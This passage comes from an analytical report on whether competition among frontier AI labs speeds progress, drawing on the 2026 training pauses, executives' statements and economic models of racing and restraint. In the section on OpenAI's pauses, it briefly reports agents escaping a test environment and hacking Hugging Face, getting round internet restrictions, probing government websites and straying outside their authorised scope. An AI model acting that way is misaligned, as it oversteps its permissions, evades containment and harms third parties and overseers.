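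The five labs also repeat one another's work. The most visible repetition is in the final training runs, but Epoch AI found from the accounts of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, that these runs use only a minority of research compute. Experiments use more of it. If five labs each run the same failed experiment, four of them waste their compute, and because companies seldom publish failures, the next lab may well run it again. Nobody outside the labs knows how common this is, but whether several labs make faster progress than one depends on it, as the calculation for a split research budget showed.

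OpenAI promised openness when it was founded in 2015 and published its first language model in full. From GPT-3 onward, it and much of the industry kept their models and training procedures secret (Björkegren, 2026, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*). OpenAI had said that powerful models could do harm, while others noted that the secrecy began when the models became commercially useful. Disclosure has continued to fall. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates what developers reveal about their training data, tests and known failures, dropped from 58 to 40 in a year, according to the blog stephenvantran (2026).

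Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, has given a similar explanation for the company's cuts to METR's report. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the cause of Anthropic's speed-up was commercially sensitive and that publishing it could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". This is direct evidence that a developer is withholding a method that would help its rivals. McCandlish is also concerned about safety, so Anthropic might keep some of the method secret even if it had nothing to lose commercially.

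Secrecy hasn't kept the leaders far ahead. DeepSeek released R1 only 34 days after OpenAI released o1, and R1 scored three points lower. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by four months, up from about three months in October 2025. The lag is longer in some skills, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity. The gap among the top models as a whole shrank during 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

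Followers can catch up by studying a leader's published work, training on its models' answers, hiring its staff or making the same discovery independently. The lags are the same in each case, so they can't be used to measure how much knowledge passes between labs. The effect of staff movement is especially hard to assess. A researcher who changes employer brings years of knowledge about what failed, which could prevent much duplicated work, but nobody has published an estimate of how much sooner a second lab makes an advance because of such moves.

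Imitation also helps the frontier less than it helps the followers. If a lab copies a method and reaches the same score four months later, the best available model is no better than before. The frontier gains only if the follower then improves on the method, or if the leader works harder because it will soon lose its advantage. DeepSeek's open release allowed other researchers to build on R1, so it may have helped the frontier more than one would infer from the ECI scores of DeepSeek's own models.

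### Data for a proper estimate

Much of the necessary data exists inside the labs. Anthropic gave METR the scores of unreleased models, the history of its training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and records that attribute advances to particular members of staff, as thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes. METR used this data to explain Anthropic's speed, and it wasn't looking for the influence of rivals. Measuring that influence would take similar records from several labs, together with

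- each decision to buy compute, with the revenue forecast at the time and the reasons that managers gave
- logs of experiments, including failures, which an independent reviewer could compare across labs to measure duplication
- the date on which each lab first used an important method, and whether it came from a publication, a new employee or the lab's own research.

The purchase decisions would help most with the first column of the table of growth rates. Suppose a lab planned to triple its compute, then raised the plan to a fivefold increase the week after a rival announced a larger data centre, while its revenue forecast stayed the same. We could then attribute the difference to rivalry with some confidence. Managers' stated reasons would be less reliable, since a manager who already wanted a larger budget could cite a rival's spending to justify it.

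Even complete records would only describe a world in which every lab had strong rivals. To isolate the effect of rivalry, we would also need data from times when a rival weakened for reasons unrelated to customers or technology, such as a pause in training after a safety incident.

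## What happens when one developer slows down

A safety incident or a government order can slow down one developer while chips, known methods and customers' needs stay the same. If its rivals then change their pace, the change in competition is the likely reason.

When one developer slows down, its rivals might slow down too, because a weaker competitor is less of a threat and they can test more or spend less. Or they might speed up, because taking the lead now seems possible. Only slowing down would support the claim that strong rivals make each other faster. Speeding up would also be a sign of rivalry, but it would mean that progress is faster when a competitor is weaker. If the rivals' pace didn't change, either they weren't responding to that competitor or the two effects cancelled out.

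### The interruptions of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back models or training during the year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had withheld Claude Mythos, a model that already worked, from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of the company. Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that nobody had noticed for almost two decades. In June, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 after the US government raised security concerns, and relaunched it in early July, less than a month after its first release.

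OpenAI's interruptions affected training as well as releases. In July, its agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

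The next pause was broader. By 25 September, OpenAI had said it would stop all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced this decision to an agent that got round internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI gave no end date. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

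Anthropic also interrupted some of its training. It disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It later delayed the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January at the earliest, to improve security and alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay.

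### What rivals did next

| Interruption | Length | Rivals' releases during or soon after it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos | February to June | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 |
| Anthropic suspends Fable 5 | less than a month, to early July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Moonshot's Kimi K3 |
| OpenAI's August pause | two weeks, longer for the largest run | Anthropic's Fable 5.1 (164 on the ECI) and Opus 5.5 (level with Astra) |
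| OpenAI's September pause | from about 25 September, end unknown | Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2 (174 on the ECI); Google's Gemini 4 models |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | November to January at least | Google's Gemini 4 Neon; too recent to judge |

OpenAI kept setting records while Anthropic withheld Mythos, and the public frontier continued to rise at its usual rate until June. But OpenAI could hardly have reacted to Mythos before April, when Anthropic revealed the model's abilities. A withheld model is also still a threat to competitors, since its developer can release it at any time and use it for research in the meantime.

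The August pause barely weakened OpenAI as a competitor. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra sixteen days after announcing the pause and took the lead on the ECI. Anthropic therefore had little reason to slow down and little time to take advantage of the pause.

OpenAI's September pause is a better test because it was broader and the company's next flagship model never reached the public. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 7 October, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Anthropic had promised both models before OpenAI announced the pause, so neither launch is evidence that Anthropic reacted to it.

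On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored eight points more than Astra had 67 days earlier. At the usual 15 points a year, the record would have risen by less than three points in that time. Anthropic probably didn't speed up to take an open lead, because the acceleration that METR found inside the company began nearly a year before the pause.

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted news article. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on Artificial Analysis' coding-agent index. Google must have started pretraining at least the early ones long before September, so the timing of the releases is weak evidence that it was responding to OpenAI's trouble.

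### Why the pauses reveal so little

At 15 points a year, the best ECI score rises by 1.7 points in six weeks. It would therefore have ended up 1.7 points below the trend if every rival had stopped work for that time, or 1.7 points above it if every rival had doubled its pace. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval extends about six points from the trend, so we couldn't have detected either reaction from the scores.

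The models released in those weeks were also mostly complete already, even Fable 5.2, which came out 45 days after the September pause. A rival that changed its research plans in September would release the results in 2027. It would also have little reason to change those plans if it expected the pause to end within weeks.

Several labs were also slowing down at once. In June, the US government delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's models, and in August both companies were restricting their own training. Amodei wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. The incident that weakened OpenAI therefore gave its rivals a reason for caution unrelated to competition. If Anthropic had slowed down that autumn, we couldn't have told whether it did so because it felt less threatened by OpenAI or because it feared a similar accident.

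Rivals may not know that a competitor has slowed down. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will be able to see when it begins. A rival could have learned of the delay from the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, which mentioned a postponement of "more than a month". By then, Google had begun its series of Gemini 4 releases.

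### What developers say about slowing down alone

Because the releases offer so little evidence, people often turn to what developers say. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. The full text appears in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The Decoder noted that they didn't ask for a pause.

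In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The limits on the rate of progress depend on other companies agreeing to them, and Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Altman agreed that the frontier needs to be paced and promised to admit evaluators too.

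These statements are good evidence that people inside the labs feel pressure from rivals, but poor evidence of how much faster that pressure makes anyone work. The speakers also have interests of their own. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for restraint. A limit on everyone's speed could protect the company in front. The belief that nobody can slow down alone also gives a company that doesn't want to slow down an excuse to continue.

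Self-interest doesn't explain everything. The signatories included staff of companies that were behind, and a common limit might have kept those companies behind. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit over what he saw as a race between the company and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

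In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argued that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, but conceded, against his company's interest, that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz took this to mean that Anthropic's own racing induces others to race. Amodei's concession is the most direct support from a lab's chief executive for the claim that rivalry speeds up progress, but he did not estimate the size of the effect.

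Anthropic's delay also shows that a lab can slow down alone, at least a little. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, ridiculed a related promise to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in capability research. Anthropic had warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Yet its shares were up about 8% on the morning Amodei announced the delay. Some of that rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the stock that day, but investors evidently didn't see the delay as disastrous.

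Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's decision to hold back a model. If Meta did so without waiting for other developers, it is a counterexample to the letter. But Meta has never held the ECI lead, so it had less to lose from a delay than OpenAI or Anthropic would.

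The US government rejected a slowdown, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying "We can't pause" because China wouldn't. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Bessent and the letter's signatories therefore agree that slowing down alone puts whoever does it at a disadvantage, but they disagree about whether others could be persuaded to join.

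Elon Musk, who runs the company behind Grok, endorsed Amodei's call but expected research to continue. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports his view that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would delay releases without changing the pace of progress.

### Why one lab's restraint achieves little in Gan's model

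Gan models a lab's decision whether to slow down alone. In the model, each extra month of delay gives safety research more time, which reduces the risk of catastrophe. The lab accepts the delay if the lower risk makes up for arriving later.

If one rule binds all three labs, delay costs them only the wait for their profits, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. Slowing down is then worthwhile as long as another month cuts the cumulative danger by at least that much. A lab deciding for itself demands a cut of 8.3%, or 33 times as much:

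- 0.25% for the wait, as under the common rule
- 0.5% because the lab bears the whole cost of its delay but reduces only its own third of the danger
- 7.5% because its rivals become more likely to win the commercial prize.

This is why a period that would last 69 months under a common rule lasts 18 months when three labs race. If one lab almost stops its research while the others remain free to choose, those labs cut research from 50% to 35% of their compute. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, which is only 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve.

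Gan's formula for arrival dates also gives the effect on speed. With a research share of 35%, the two remaining labs need about 20 months instead of 18, so one lab's near-withdrawal delays the frontier by two months, compared with 51 months under the common rule. At any given level of capability and compute, the remaining labs work about 16% more slowly. On the ECI, a slowdown of that size would amount to less than 0.3 points in six weeks, so even if Gan is right, the pauses of 2026 would have had no visible effect.

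In the model, rivals sometimes slow down when one lab does, but not always. When one of three evenly matched labs drops out, each remaining lab's chance of winning rises from a third to about a half. A month's head start shifts the odds most when two labs are level, so speed becomes more valuable. But each lab also expects to earn more and has more to lose in a catastrophe, which favours caution. The size of the prize determines which effect is stronger. The figures below follow from Gan's formula.

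| Prize compared with a lab's other value | Change in the reward for speed when one of three labs drops out |
|---|---|
| 10 times as large | −19% |
| 3 times as large (Gan's assumption) | −10% |
| equal | 0% |
| half as large | +5% |

In the model, then, both predictions about a pause can be correct, depending on a quantity that nobody has measured.

The larger problem is that Gan fitted the strength of the contest to an assumed racing speed. If labs hurry for another reason, such as not believing in the danger, the calculation still counts the effect as rivalry. With a contest half as strong, the same three labs take 29.4 months. We can't use the model to determine which strength is right, because the fit already assumes that the labs are racing.

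In Gan's own checks, the result depends on the probability of catastrophe at full speed. If that probability is below about 11.8%, the labs work faster than Gan assumed even when arriving early brings no advantage in the contest, so a commercial race would not be needed to explain their speed.

Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September. It commits them to safety controls and audits but lets each choose its own speed. In the model, such an agreement can reduce risk without slowing anyone down.

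### Models in which restraint can spread

Two other models from 2026 allow more scope for a rival to slow down too. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose their speed at every moment, while safety advances at a fixed rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Three outcomes are possible, depending on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety.

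- When the danger is low, both firms race, and both prefer racing to a safe pace.
- When it is high, permanent racing can't last, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does.
- In between, the firms may either race or keep to the safe pace. Both would prefer the safe pace, but neither can bring it about alone.

The firms are caught in the trap the letter describes only in the middle case. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down briefly against a rival that always races earns 1.5% less than if it had kept racing. If the rival instead slows down once it has caught up, the leader's brief slowdown leads to lasting safety.

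In both cases, the follower races until it has caught up. We should therefore expect rivals to continue at full speed in the weeks after a leader slows down, even if they are willing to cooperate later. We can't tell which case we are in from the releases that followed the pauses of 2026. We would need to know when a rival caught up and what it did next. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

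*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, is more optimistic about unilateral restraint. If one company can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Gan finds that competitors do so only when the prize is large enough. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues also find that firms may race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off overall, since a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. That could explain why an executive asks for common rules while continuing to build.

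In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a race against an opponent. They chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and their choices also depended on the opponent's earlier choices. A leader's pause might therefore lead its rivals to take fewer risks, both by letting them catch up and by setting an example. But developers can't change course as easily as players in a short game, because they have data centres on order and models halfway through training.
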